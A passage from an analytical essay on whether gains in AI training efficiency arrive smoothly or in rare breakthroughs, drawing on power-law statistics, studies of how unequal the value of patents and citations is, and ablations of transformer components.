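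Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist, left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In a November 2025 interview, summarised in 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said more data and compute would still help, but another leap like those of the previous decade would be hard to achieve that way, so the field was returning to research. He thinks the basic problem is that models generalise much worse than people. A model can excel at a task and then fail when the setting changes.

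SSI has said very little about its solution and published no research in its first two years. In July 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest a reported $5 billion and to supply chips that should increase SSI's compute about tenfold, according to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026). Sutskever said that SSI now had research worth scaling up. The following month, *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* (גלעד, 2026) reported that SSI's planned product would address the limited memory of current models and adapt to each user in real time.

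Investors clearly take these ideas seriously, but that doesn't show how well the ideas work. The deal with Nvidia fits Greenblatt's expectations better than Byrnes's, because SSI is looking for a different way of learning and wants a very large computer, rather than a gaming card, to develop it.

### Past gains and future limits

Someone can accept Byrnes's estimate of where past gains came from without accepting the claim by LeCun and Sutskever about what current methods can't do, or the reverse. They could credit the transformer with most of the progress so far and still expect transformers to reach general ability with more compute, better data and further training. Yudkowsky, who has long stressed the importance of architecture, has written that he can imagine scaling a system to human level and beyond without the extra tricks he once thought necessary. Hanson thinks most progress comes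 in small steps, but in 2017 he also thought the tools of the time were far from enough for human-level AI.

The two claims also need different evidence. Ablations can show how much each method contributed to past gains, but not what a larger or better-trained language model will be unable to do. To show that, researchers have to find tasks on which language models stop improving even with much more compute and suitable training.

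A new approach might not show up as a compute-equivalent gain. The gain has no finite value on a task that the old method can never do. A world model could make robots far more capable without changing the compute needed to train a chatbot. Conversely, a better way of training language models could cut that compute tenfold without a change of paradigm.

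## How large and small gains can add up to a smooth curve

Some people accept that a few innovations are far larger than the rest but still expect steady progress overall, for two main reasons. First, if a field makes enough separate improvements, good and bad luck roughly cancel out. Second, researchers may switch to a new method just as the old one stops yielding gains, so the new method continues the trend instead of breaking it.

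### Amodei's mix of gains

Dario Amodei describes a mix of frequent 1.2-fold gains, occasional twofold gains and rare tenfold gains, which fits the averaging argument. Despite this unevenness, he treated his estimate of a fourfold gain per year in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* as a trend steady enough to judge a single model against.

That model was DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company trained for a reported $6 million. Many people saw the low cost as a breakthrough. Amodei replied that the American models it competed with were about a year old, so the trend alone would make an equally good model about four times cheaper. He also judged V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two, which raised the expected saving to about eightfold. Anthropic's own comparable model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so V3 was on trend at best. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing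 for limits on chip exports to China, so he had an interest in this conclusion, but his reasoning is sound if the trend is real.

The smoothness of total progress depends heavily on how often gains of each size occur. Suppose a lab finds three 1.2-fold gains a year, a twofold gain every two years and a tenfold gain every five years, at random times. These made-up rates give average progress of 3.9-fold a year, close to his guess. The tenfold gains supply only a third of the average log-gain but three quarters of its variance, the standard measure of how much it fluctuates. A typical year without a tenfold gain brings 2.4-fold progress, and a year with one brings 24-fold. Even over a decade, the range within one standard deviation of the average runs from an 18,000-fold total gain to a 32-million-fold one. Progress from a mix like this would look smooth only if tenfold gains were much rarer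 or something spread out their effects.

### Alexander's argument about timing

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that human-level AI need not be far away even if language models can't get there. In the past, he says, new approaches let developers keep turning compute into results after an older approach stopped doing so efficiently. Labs have little reason to risk a replacement while language models still improve with scale. If the models stall, he expects a few months of confusion while labs try ideas they already have, after which progress would resume where it left off, at the same rate.

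This requires a good replacement to be available when the old method stalls. Alexander's own list of landmark discoveries gives some reason to doubt that one always will be, because it has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. He points out that the field now has far more researchers, which makes another 43-year gap unlikely, but a five-year gap would still clearly break the trend.

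The argument is also better at explaining why the curve might not flatten than why it might not jump. If a new method were ten times as efficient at today's scale, a lab would want it immediately, even if the old one was still improving. Amodei expects new approaches to disturb the trend temporarily. He writes that when companies began training models to reason, spending $1 million on this stage instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. Progress can be unusually fast until spending on the new approach catches up.

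### When gains average out

The averaging argument can be made precise. Recall that if gains follow a power law starting at 1, log-gains are exponentially distributed. For an exponent $a$:

$$P(\text{gain} > x) = x^{-a} \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(\text{log-gain} > \ell) = e^{-a\ell}$$

(These are natural logarithms.) The average log-gain is $1/a$, and so is the standard deviation. If $n$ independent methods are combined, the average total is $n/a$. The standard deviation of the total is only $\sqrt{n}/a$, because high and low values partly cancel. As a fraction of the average, the total therefore varies by

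$$\frac{\sqrt{n}/a}{n/a} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This is 10 percent for 100 methods and 32 percent for ten. If methods arrive at unpredictable times, their number is also random, and the figure for an average of 100 methods rises to 14 percent.

For example, suppose 100 methods are expected to cut training compute 1,000-fold over a decade. If the logarithm of that gain varies by 10 percent, the gain ranges from 500-fold to 2,000-fold. In a single year, with ten methods, the expected gain is twofold and ranges from 1.6-fold to 2.5-fold. The same process looks much steadier over a decade than from one year to the next.

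However, this example leaves almost no room for breakthroughs. A hundred methods that multiply to 1,000 have an average gain of only 1.07-fold, which requires an exponent of about 14.5. The chance that a given method reaches tenfold is about 1 in 300 trillion. With an exponent of 2, one method in 100 is a breakthrough, but the average gain is 1.65-fold. About 14 methods would account for the 1,000-fold fall, and the total would vary by 27 percent.

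If gains follow a single power law, progress can't easily be very smooth and also include regular breakthroughs, though either is possible alone. In a field with many 1.2-fold gains and a noticeable number of tenfold ones, the log-gains must be more unequal than an exponential distribution allows.

### When one gain can dominate

If the log-gains themselves have a power-law tail, averaging smooths them less. The economist Xavier Gabaix studied a similar problem for companies in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2011). If an economy had a million equal firms whose output each varied independently by 12 percent a year, total output would vary by only about 0.012 percent. Actual economies vary by around 1 percent. Gabaix argued that much of the difference comes from very large firms, whose ups and downs are too big for other firms to offset. In 2000, for example, Nokia alone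 contributed 1.6 percentage points of Finland's economic growth.

His reasoning carries over to log-gains. The largest of $n$ values is usually near the level that one value in $n$ exceeds. Under a power law with exponent $a$, that level grows as $n^{1/a}$. If $a$ is above 1, the average is finite and the total grows in proportion to $n$. The largest value's share of the total therefore shrinks as

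$$\frac{n^{1/a}}{n} = n^{1/a - 1}$$

For exponents between 1 and 2, the total's relative fluctuations shrink at the same rate. With an exponent of 1.5 and 100 innovations, the formula gives about 22 percent, compared with 10 percent in the ordinary case. The 22 percent is only a rough estimate, because the standard deviation is infinite and the formula leaves out a factor that varies randomly. It is more informative to compare how many innovations it takes to halve the fluctuations. That normally takes four times as many, but it takes eight times as many with an exponent of 1.5 and about 2,000 times as many with 1.1. For exponents of 2 or more, the fluctuations shrink at roughly the ordinary rate.

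The fluctuations are also lopsided. In *Large Deviations Of Sums Mainly Due To Just One Summand*, Pinelis (2021) proves a version of the well-known result that, when the exponent is below 2, an unusually large total almost always comes from one enormous value rather than from many fairly large ones.

*Economic returns of research* (Sornette and Zajdenweber, 1998) simulated how power-law returns to research would affect economic growth. Sornette and Zajdenweber had no good data on those returns, so they used film revenues as a stand-in. In 1993 these had an exponent of about 1.3, and *Jurassic Park* earned almost forty times as much as the hundredth most successful film. In one simulation, a country spends 1 percent of its output on research each year and receives a random return drawn from this power law. Research adds about 1 percent a year to growth on average, but a few lucky discoveries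 produce most of that growth. Their formula implies that only about one year in six reaches the average and that research loses money in about 60 percent of years.

A forecaster who saw only a run of ordinary years would underestimate the long-run rate and have no warning of the next jump. The simulation therefore shows why a short, smooth record can't rule out a heavy tail in the log-gains. It can't show that gains in research have such a tail, because film revenues are weak evidence about the size of discoveries.

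When the exponent $a$ is below 1, the largest value remains a substantial part of the total however many values there are. Nguyen (2018) collects the main theorems in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples with Regularly Varying Tail*. Even with many values, the largest value's share still varies randomly from one history to another, but the ratio of the total to the largest value averages $1/(1-a)$. The total is therefore on average twice the largest value at an exponent of 0.5, and three times at two thirds. In the second case, the largest value's average share must be at least a third. Sornette and Zajdenweber put this share at about a fifth, which seems too low.

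Progress of this kind wouldn't look like a steady exponential trend, even over a long period. The total log-gain from $n$ innovations would grow roughly as $n^{1/a}$, so with $a = 0.5$, doubling the number of innovations would quadruple the log-gain.

A power law in log-gains also can't continue forever. Suppose the smallest gain is 4 percent and the log-gains have an exponent of 1.5. The average gain is then about 1.13-fold, and one method in 440 is a tenfold breakthrough. With an exponential distribution that has the same average, only one in 200 million would be. The power law looks more realistic for tenfold gains, but it also makes one method in 6,400 a millionfold improvement, only about 15 times rarer than a tenfold one, which is very hard to believe. If gains have an upper limit, ordinary averaging eventually returns, but only after several innovations have come close to that limit.

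Many small improvements can only partly hide the heavy tail. *Power Laws in Economics and Finance* (Gabaix, 2008) gives the rule that a sum of independent quantities inherits the heaviest tail among them. If routine engineering brings steady gains and new methods bring gains that follow a power law, the combined log-gain still has the power-law tail. The engineering makes each jump smaller relative to the total, but it doesn't make large jumps rarer.

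### Gains that arrive together

All of these calculations assume that innovations are independent, which is often false. One new method can make several others possible, as Muon did in the NanoGPT speedrun. If gains tend to be large or small together, they cancel less. With exponential log-gains and a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, the relative variation of the total becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

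For 100 innovations, even a correlation of 0.1 raises the variation from 10 percent to 33 percent. Adding more innovations barely lowers it, because it cannot fall below the square root of the correlation, $\sqrt{\rho}$, which here is 32 percent.

Correlation over time has a similar effect. Sornette and Zajdenweber consider a case where a year with many discoveries makes further discoveries more likely for a long time afterwards. If the correlation between two years falls with the square root of the time between them, a record has to be 16 times as long to halve the relative fluctuations, compared with four times as long if the years are independent.

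Correlations can also make progress smoother. When two methods fix the same weakness, whichever comes second adds less, so a large gain tends to reduce later ones. If Alexander is right, labs look hardest for a new approach when the old one is disappointing, which would also smooth progress. Nobody seems to have measured whether these effects outweigh the clustering, so the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule could be wrong in either direction.

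### Why large portfolios of inventions still swing

Economists have studied how returns average out across real innovations, partly because investors want to know whether backing many projects protects them from bad luck. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) found that the top tenth of innovations captured between 48 and 93 percent of the returns, depending on the sample, and concluded that returns would vary substantially even with a large number of projects. Scherer (1998) had earlier suggested, in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, that such inequality might even affect the business cycle.

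Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, used simulations to investigate where the inequality comes from. In the simplest, they invested $1,000 in each of 100 imaginary technology companies with the same prospects. Each company's value grew by an average of about 1 percent a month, with random variation similar to that of real technology shares. The ten most valuable companies held 31 percent of the total after two years and 67 percent after ten. Among the 110 real companies they had followed, the top tenth held 62 percent, so luck alone can produce roughly the inequality seen between real companies.

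A more detailed model simulated the race to develop each product. The first firms to finish took the largest market shares, competition reduced profits, and newer technology eventually made the product obsolete. The top tenth of winning firms earned only about a quarter of all profits when potential profits were spread evenly over a range, but up to 55 percent when potential profits were very unequal. The higher figure is close to those for new drugs but well short of those for patents, where the top tenth captured more than 80 percent. Accumulated luck and unequal opportunities probably both matter.

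Scherer and colleagues explain why large portfolios may not help, though they did not simulate them in these experiments. In most of their data, the most valuable innovations had a tail exponent below 1, and at that level the average return does not stabilize as the portfolio grows.

The portfolio results don't apply directly to algorithms, because an investor's profits add up, while compute-equivalent gains multiply. If gains had a power-law exponent of 0.5, as unequal as some patent values, their logarithms would still be exponentially distributed and would average out at the ordinary rate. Similarly, in the simulation of 100 companies, the logarithm of each company's value was a sum of 120 ordinary monthly changes, and the extreme inequality appeared only when the values were measured in dollars. The portfolio results would apply to algorithmic progress if log-gains were as unequal as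 profits, but we can't tell from data on profits whether they are.

### Progress as the best of many draws

Sums are a natural model when each innovation builds on earlier ones. Often, though, a new technique replaces the old one, and only the best technique matters. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) models progress this way to explain why patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant in the United States over four decades while research employment grew sixfold.

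In Kortum's model, researchers draw techniques at random from a distribution of efficiencies. Most draws are worse than the best existing technique and change nothing. After $n$ draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about $1/n$, so it takes more and more researchers to keep finding breakthroughs at the same rate.

Whether this produces steady exponential growth depends on the tail of the distribution. If efficiencies follow a power law with exponent $a$, the best of $n$ draws grows roughly as $n^{1/a}$. If the exponent is 2 and the total number of draws doubles every year, the best technique improves by 41 percent a year on average, in steps about 17 months apart. Each new record's gain over the old one follows the same power law, however advanced the field is. With an exponent of 2, about one record in 100 is at least a tenfold improvement.

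This process is steadier than a sum of independent gains. In a sum, a lucky breakthrough has no effect on later gains, so the total can drift further and further from its trend. In Kortum's model, a large breakthrough raises the standard that later draws must beat, so the next record tends to take longer to arrive. With an exponent of 2, the best technique still improves in jumps, but it usually stays within about a factor of two of its trend, however long the process runs.

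Jones (2023), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, showed that this kind of model can produce exponential growth without a power law, which had seemed necessary, if new ideas are combinations of existing ones. $N$ ingredients can be combined in $2^N$ ways, so 20 ingredients give about a million combinations and 40 give about a trillion. If the efficiencies of these combinations have a thin, exponential tail, the best of $n$ draws grows only with the logarithm of $n$. That would normally be far too slow, but the logarithm of $2^N$ is proportional to $N$. The efficiency of the best combination therefore grows exponentially if the number of ingredients does.

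Jones also gives a general theorem that links the best draw to the number of draws and the shape of the tail. The best of $n$ draws is roughly the level that one draw in $n$ exceeds, and this gives a different condition for steady exponential growth in each case:

| Tail of the efficiencies | Chance that a draw exceeds $x$ | Typical best of $n$ draws | How the total number of draws must grow |
|---|---|---|---|
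| Exponential | $e^{-x}$ | $\ln n$ | Combinatorially, as $2^N$ with $N$ growing exponentially |
| Power law | $x^{-a}$ | $n^{1/a}$ | Exponentially |
| Power law in the logarithm | $(\ln x)^{-a}$ | $e^{n^{1/a}}$ | As a power of time, $t^a$ |

In the last row, the log-gains have a heavy tail. With an exponent of 1, even a constant number of draws each year would give exponential growth. If the number of draws grew exponentially, progress would be faster than exponential. Research effort in AI has grown very quickly, so a steady trend is some evidence against a tail this heavy, if progress works like the best of many draws.

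It is much harder to distinguish Kortum's model from Jones's using a growth curve, yet they imply very different chances of large improvements in the future. In Kortum's model, tenfold improvements make up a constant share of new records. In Jones's thin-tailed case, each new record beats the old one by about the same absolute amount, so the percentage gains shrink. A typical improvement is 10 percent when efficiency is 10 but 1 percent when it is 100, and tenfold improvements practically disappear. A forecaster therefore can't estimate the chance of a breakthrough from a smooth trend alone, and needs data on the sizes of individual gains.

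Neither model describes AI research closely. Labs usually add methods to a training recipe instead of choosing one winner, although they came closer to choosing one when the transformer replaced older networks. In Jones's version, researchers would also need good judgement about which combinations to try, because nobody can test trillions of them when each test means training a model. Both models also depend on the search continuing to expand. If the number of draws per year in Kortum's model stopped growing, the total would take longer and longer to double, and progress would slow even though the supply of good ideas had not changed.

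## How unequal inventions and discoveries are in value

Apart from the NanoGPT speedrun, there is little data on the sizes of individual gains in AI. Researchers know more about the value of other inventions, which they usually measure in money, and of scientific papers, which they compare by citations. Citations are spread very unequally among papers, and money is spread much more unequally among inventions.

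### What inventions earned

The estimate by Scherer and Harhoff that the top tenth of innovations captures 48 to 93 percent of the returns rests on eight sets of data. Scherer and colleagues give the details, counting two generations of drugs as one set:

| Sample | Measure of value | Share of the top 10% | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 772 German inventions | Owners' estimates | 88% | 0.87 |
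| 222 American inventions patented in Germany | Owners' estimates | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| 118 groups of Harvard patents | Royalties, 1977–95 | 84% | 0.71 |
| 350–466 groups of patents from six US universities | Royalties in each year, 1991–94 | 92–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| 383 start-ups | Value of the investment | 62% | 0.97 |
| 670 start-ups | Value of the investment | 59% | 0.90 |
| 110 technology companies | Share value in 1995 | 62% | 0.82 |
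| 98 drugs from the 1970s | Estimated profits | 55% | 1.22 |
| 66 drugs from 1980–84 | Estimated profits | 48% | 1.36 |

Some of these figures probably understate the true inequality. The first two rows include only patents whose owners paid DM 16,075 in fees to keep each one in force until 1995, so they leave out many lapsed patents worth very little. The drug figures assume the same profit margin for every drug, but the best sellers may well have had higher margins.

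Inequality also depends on what counts as one innovation. Patents, which cover the narrowest ideas, are the most unequal in value. Drugs are the least unequal, perhaps because several patents often protect one drug, so its profits combine the value of several inventions.

### Lognormal or power law

Economists agree that the value of inventions is very unequal but disagree about the shape of the distribution. Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, compared three candidate distributions on German and American patents and found that a lognormal fitted better than a power law. Scherer reached a similar conclusion for university royalties, drugs and start-ups. Mark Schankerman studied French patents from 1969 to 1982 and also favoured the lognormal in all four technology fields, according to LESI's *Apportioning value in patent portfolio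 license and sale agreements*. He inferred the patents' values from owners' decisions to renew them. These decisions are weak evidence about the most valuable patents, because the owners of good and spectacular patents alike pay the renewal fee.

Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, agree that the distributions look roughly lognormal overall but argue that the largest values are more common than a lognormal would predict. They used Dutch and British owners' valuations and Harvard's licence revenues, and estimated the tail exponent from the largest values alone. Their estimates ranged from about 0.6 to 1, and a distribution with an exponent that low has no finite average.

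Sornette and Zajdenweber are often cited for the same claim, but their evidence is weaker. The film revenues they used as a stand-in for research had an exponent of about 1.5 over 18 years, which implies a finite average and an infinite variance. They say only that an exponent below 1 is possible for research. They had about 20 films for most years, so each year's estimate has an error of about 25 percent.

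The two shapes are hard to tell apart because a wide lognormal looks like a power law over a long range. If you plot the number of inventions above each value on logarithmic axes, a power law gives a straight line, while a lognormal bends downwards. How fast it bends depends on $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the logarithms, which also determines how much the top inventions hold:

$$\text{share of the top fraction } p = \Phi(\sigma - z_p)$$

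Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_p$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a fraction $p$ exceeds (1.28 for the top tenth). For the top tenth to hold 88 percent of the value, as in the German sample, $\sigma$ must be about 2.46. This lognormal has the same slope as a power law with an exponent of 0.71 at the edge of the top tenth and 1.08 at the edge of the top hundredth. Scherer and colleagues' estimate of 0.87, from the top 81 patents, lies between the two.

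The two distributions therefore agree about most of what anyone can observe in a sample of this size. They disagree about events rarer than that. If they match at the value that one patent in ten exceeds, the rarer values are these multiples of it:

| Exceeded by one patent in | Lognormal, $\sigma$ = 2.46 | Power law, exponent 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 85 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,100 | 560,000 |

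A sample of 772 patents should contain about eight beyond the threshold in the first row and at most one or two beyond the second, so it is too small to settle a dispute about the third.

A common test for telling a power law from a lognormal distribution, described in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), calculates how likely the data would be under each and favours the one with the higher likelihood. According to *Are human interactivity times lognormal?* (2016), even this test could not clearly separate the two in the data that the 2007 paper examined. The test did favour a power law for the time people took to add friends, but that dataset had 7 million observations.

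Even a visible bend in the curve doesn't rule out a power law. Scherer and colleagues generated 200 values from a pure power law, then let each invention's value rise or fall with those of its neighbours, as happens when inventions complement or replace each other. This made the curve bend downwards, although the original values had no such bend.

The dispute matters less than it seems for an investor with an ordinary portfolio. Even if the distribution is lognormal, and so has a finite average, it is wide enough that the average of 10,000 inventions would still vary by about 20 percent. The dispute matters far more for predicting the size of the century's largest invention.

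### Citations are less unequal

Citation counts are the other common measure, and Hanson's proposed test uses them. He relied on a pattern reported in *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008), which covers 14 fields. The paper rescales citation counts to make fields comparable, so an aerospace engineering paper with 20 citations scores higher than a developmental biology paper with 100. A single lognormal distribution with a variance of 1.3 fits the rescaled counts well in all the fields.

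With that variance, the formula above implies that the top tenth of papers receive about 44 percent of all citations and the top hundredth about 12 percent. The fitted variances for individual fields ranged from 1.0 to 1.8, which would put the top tenth's share between 39 and 52 percent. The field closest to AI was cybernetics, with a variance of 1.3, but that estimate was based on 704 papers from 1999, long before the methods behind today's language models.

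A larger study found more variation between fields. In *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011) applied the same rescaling to 184 fields and calculated what share of each field's papers belonged to the most-cited tenth overall. If all fields had the same distribution, chance would put about 13 of them outside the range from 9 to 11 percent, but 55 fell outside it. The extremes were 7 percent in crystallography and 14 percent in research on paper and wood. Much of the difference came from papers with no citations, which Radicchi and colleagues had left out. When uncited papers were excluded, 23 of 176 fields fell outside the range, compared with an expected 14.

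Waltman and colleagues suggest that some fields may really have a few very influential papers and many minor ones. This weakens Hanson's premise that inequality is the same everywhere, but it also makes his test more useful, since a measure that never varied couldn't reveal an unusual field. They also found much larger differences between fields when they counted three years of citations instead of ten. A test of recent machine-learning papers should therefore compare them with papers of the same age in other fields.

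The most-cited papers may have more citations than a lognormal distribution implies. *Socio-economic inequalities* (2014) describes one analysis that found a power-law tail and another, covering 110 years of *Physical Review*, that found a lognormal for most of the range. *Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals* (2014) found that, in the same data, a lognormal fits most papers and a power law fits the most-cited ones.

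The distribution of patent citations has a much thinner tail than that of monetary value. Silverberg and Verspagen estimated exponents of 3 to 5 for citations between patents. At an exponent of 4, a value ten times larger is 10,000 times rarer, compared with about six times rarer at 0.8, which is in the middle of their range for money. A forecaster who judged the chance of a very valuable invention from citations would badly underestimate it.

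Newer measures use the text of patents instead. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), Bryan Kelly and colleagues gave high scores to American patents since 1840 whose wording differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones. This works for old patents, which rarely cite each other, and helps date waves of innovation. It is less useful for measuring how unequal inventions are in value. Kelly and colleagues define breakthroughs as the patents with the highest scores, so some patents would qualify even if all inventions were similarly valuable. An invention can also change a field's vocabulary without improving performance much.

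### Does most value come from small innovations?

Hanson's *How deviant recent AI progress lumpiness* cites a "vast literature" as showing that most of the value in innovation usually lies in many small innovations. If "small" means outside the top tenth, this is true in only one of the samples measured in money, the 1980s drugs, where the lower nine tenths earned 52 percent of the total. Among patents, they earned between 7 and 19 percent.

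Citations fit the claim better. Hanson told AI Impacts that the most-cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations. The top 1 percent of papers receive 12 percent of citations, which fits his description, but the top 10 percent receive 44 percent, which is harder to call small.

Hanson has two good replies. One is that when there are many inventions, the top tenth still contains many. A country that grants 100,000 patents a year has 10,000 in its top tenth, and even a very profitable patent earns little compared with the size of the economy. A few patents can therefore earn most of one university's royalties without any single invention putting its owner far ahead of the rest of the world.

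These samples also leave out most small improvements. Nobody patents every adjustment to a machine, and start-ups that attract investors have usually promised something more ambitious. Hollander's study of rayon plants did include small improvements, and together they lowered costs more than the major ones did. Both findings can be true, because patent studies compare inventions that someone thought worth protecting, whereas Hollander measured everything that made a factory cheaper to run.

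A profitable invention need not be a large technical advance, so the 93 percent is also limited evidence for people who expect rare breakthroughs. In a study reported by Scherer and colleagues, the economist Edwin Mansfield and colleagues looked at research projects at 16 companies. On average, 57 percent of projects met their technical goals, but only 27 percent went on to earn the return the company required, so more than half of the technical successes failed commercially.

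### From money to log-gain

In AI, the same technical gain can be worth very different amounts of money. Suppose a new optimizer cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of 1.05. A lab that spends $1 billion on training saves about $48 million, and one that spends $1 million saves about $48,000, though the log-gain is the same for both. An inventor who publishes a method for anyone to use may earn nothing from it.

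So the exponents for patents should not be used as exponents for log-gains, or even for compute-equivalent gains. The patent figures can still show what different degrees of inequality would mean. Suppose 100 methods together cut training compute 1,000-fold, and the best ten supply the same share of the log-gain as the top tenth does in each kind of data:

| Inequality like that of | Share of the best ten | Their combined gain | Combined gain of the other 90 |
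|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific citations | 44% | 21× | 48× |
| 1980s drugs | 48% | 28× | 36× |
| German patents | 88% | 440× | 2.3× |

Small improvements would supply slightly more than half of the progress if AI methods were as unequal in value as citations or drugs, but would hardly matter if they were as unequal as patents. Even in the patent case, the ten best methods would have an average gain of only about 1.8-fold each, so progress could be highly concentrated without a tenfold breakthrough. A tenfold breakthrough would be necessary only if the ten best methods were also very unequal among themselves, as the best patents are.

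The NanoGPT speedrun allows a direct comparison, since it records the speed-up from each improvement. Its seven largest steps (8 percent of the 92 improvements) supplied about 65 percent of the total gain, measured in logs. The gains are somewhat more concentrated than the returns on start-ups and clearly less concentrated than those on patents. Before the last two records, the five largest steps supplied 43 percent, which is closer to the figure for drugs.

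The speedrun figure also depends on how contestants bundled their ideas, as in the second-latest record. The same problem arises on a larger scale with the transformer. The 2017 design combined several ideas, including a version of attention, which lets a network focus on the most relevant words. Translation researchers had introduced attention about three years earlier. Someone who counts the transformer as one innovation will find more concentrated progress than someone who counts its parts, even if they agree about every measurement. For forecasting, it is better to count whatever developers adopt together as one innovation, because that determines how far the cost of training falls at once.

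## Which innovations made language models cheaper to train

Rebuilding older language models and measuring how much each later change helps is a more direct way to study how unequal AI innovations are than looking at patents and citations. In the most detailed attempt, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for roughly the decade to 2023. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain and traced 88 percent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the transformer and the 2022 correction to how developers balanced model size against training text.

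The paper's first version gave a total gain of 6,930-fold, and the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, still does. Several later works quote that figure. The revision halved the total but hardly changed the share credited to each innovation.

### Small gains from most components

Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about a thirtieth the size of the smallest GPT-2. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, retuned the learning rate, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose that loss because every version could reach it.

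| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |

(Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, position encoding tells it the order of the tokens, and the activation function is a simple formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input.)

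All of these gains are less than twofold. They are smaller than the inventors' papers suggest, as is common in the literature the team surveyed. For rotary encoding, one estimate based on the original paper is a 1.7-fold gain, but the gain in an independent 2021 test was 1.1- to 1.3-fold.

The gains shrink further when combined. The team built a "retro" transformer by reversing four changes at once: the activation function, the normalisation, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was only 1.33. For the same reason, the whole path from the older LSTM network to the modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain instead of the predicted 21.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old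 engine would probably run worse there than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it, so the test exaggerates the new engine's contribution.

Even the combined results depend on the method of measurement. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from smooth curves fitted through many training runs. Comparing individual runs instead makes the modern transformer 2.7 times as efficient as the retro one and 5.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Refinements made after 2017 then account for 56 percent of the gain on a log scale, compared with 14 percent using the fitted curves. We therefore can't tell from the ablations alone whether the transformer or its refinements helped small models more.

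The tests show that the known methods account for far less than a 22,000-fold gain at this scale. The tested changes together give less than a tenfold gain, and estimates based on other papers suggest that the untested ones add less than another tenfold.

### Why the transformer's advantage grows

Most of the missing gain appears when the models get larger. To find out which changes were scale-dependent and which were scale-invariant, cutting compute by the same factor at every scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and both versions of the transformer at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. They fitted the best loss at each amount of compute $C$ with

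$$L = 1.9 + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where 1.9 is the error that no amount of training removes.

| Model | $A$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly the loss falls as compute increases. To halve the reducible part of the loss, a modern transformer needs about 1,700 times more compute, and an LSTM about 31,000 times more. The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so the refinements between them seem nearly scale-invariant. Switching from SGD to AdamW also barely changed the exponent.

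The growth of the transformer's advantage follows from the two exponents. If an LSTM with compute $C_L$ and a transformer with compute $C_T$ reach the same loss, then

$$A_L C_L^{-\alpha_L} = A_T C_T^{-\alpha_T} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{C_L}{C_T} \propto C_T^{\,\alpha_T/\alpha_L - 1}$$

The exponent on the right is about 0.39 for the modern transformer and 0.33 for the retro one. The modern transformer is about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and, based on the fitted curves, about 25 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4.

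Earlier studies disagree about whether a new network design can change the exponent. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also improve faster than LSTMs on speech. Bansal and colleagues found little difference in 2022 between transformers and transformer-LSTM hybrids, though they measured only the benefit of more data.

### The correction to model size

The second change was a better rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training text, and it required no new network. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger model. Their rule was wrong, partly because they had tested small models and left some of the parameters out of the count. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate, and demonstrated this with a model called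 Chinchilla.

Gundlach and colleagues used Hoffmann's loss formula to calculate the gain from the correction. With 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens. The corrected rule gives 5 billion parameters and about 320 billion tokens. A developer using the corrected rule needs about 3.4 times less compute to match the loss of the 41-billion-parameter model.

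The gain changes with scale in an unusual way:

| Compute with the old rule (FLOP) | Gain from the correction |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6× |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2× |
| 10²² | 3.4× |
| 10²³ | 7.3× |

The two rules agree at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the error grows as developers apply the old rule to much larger models.

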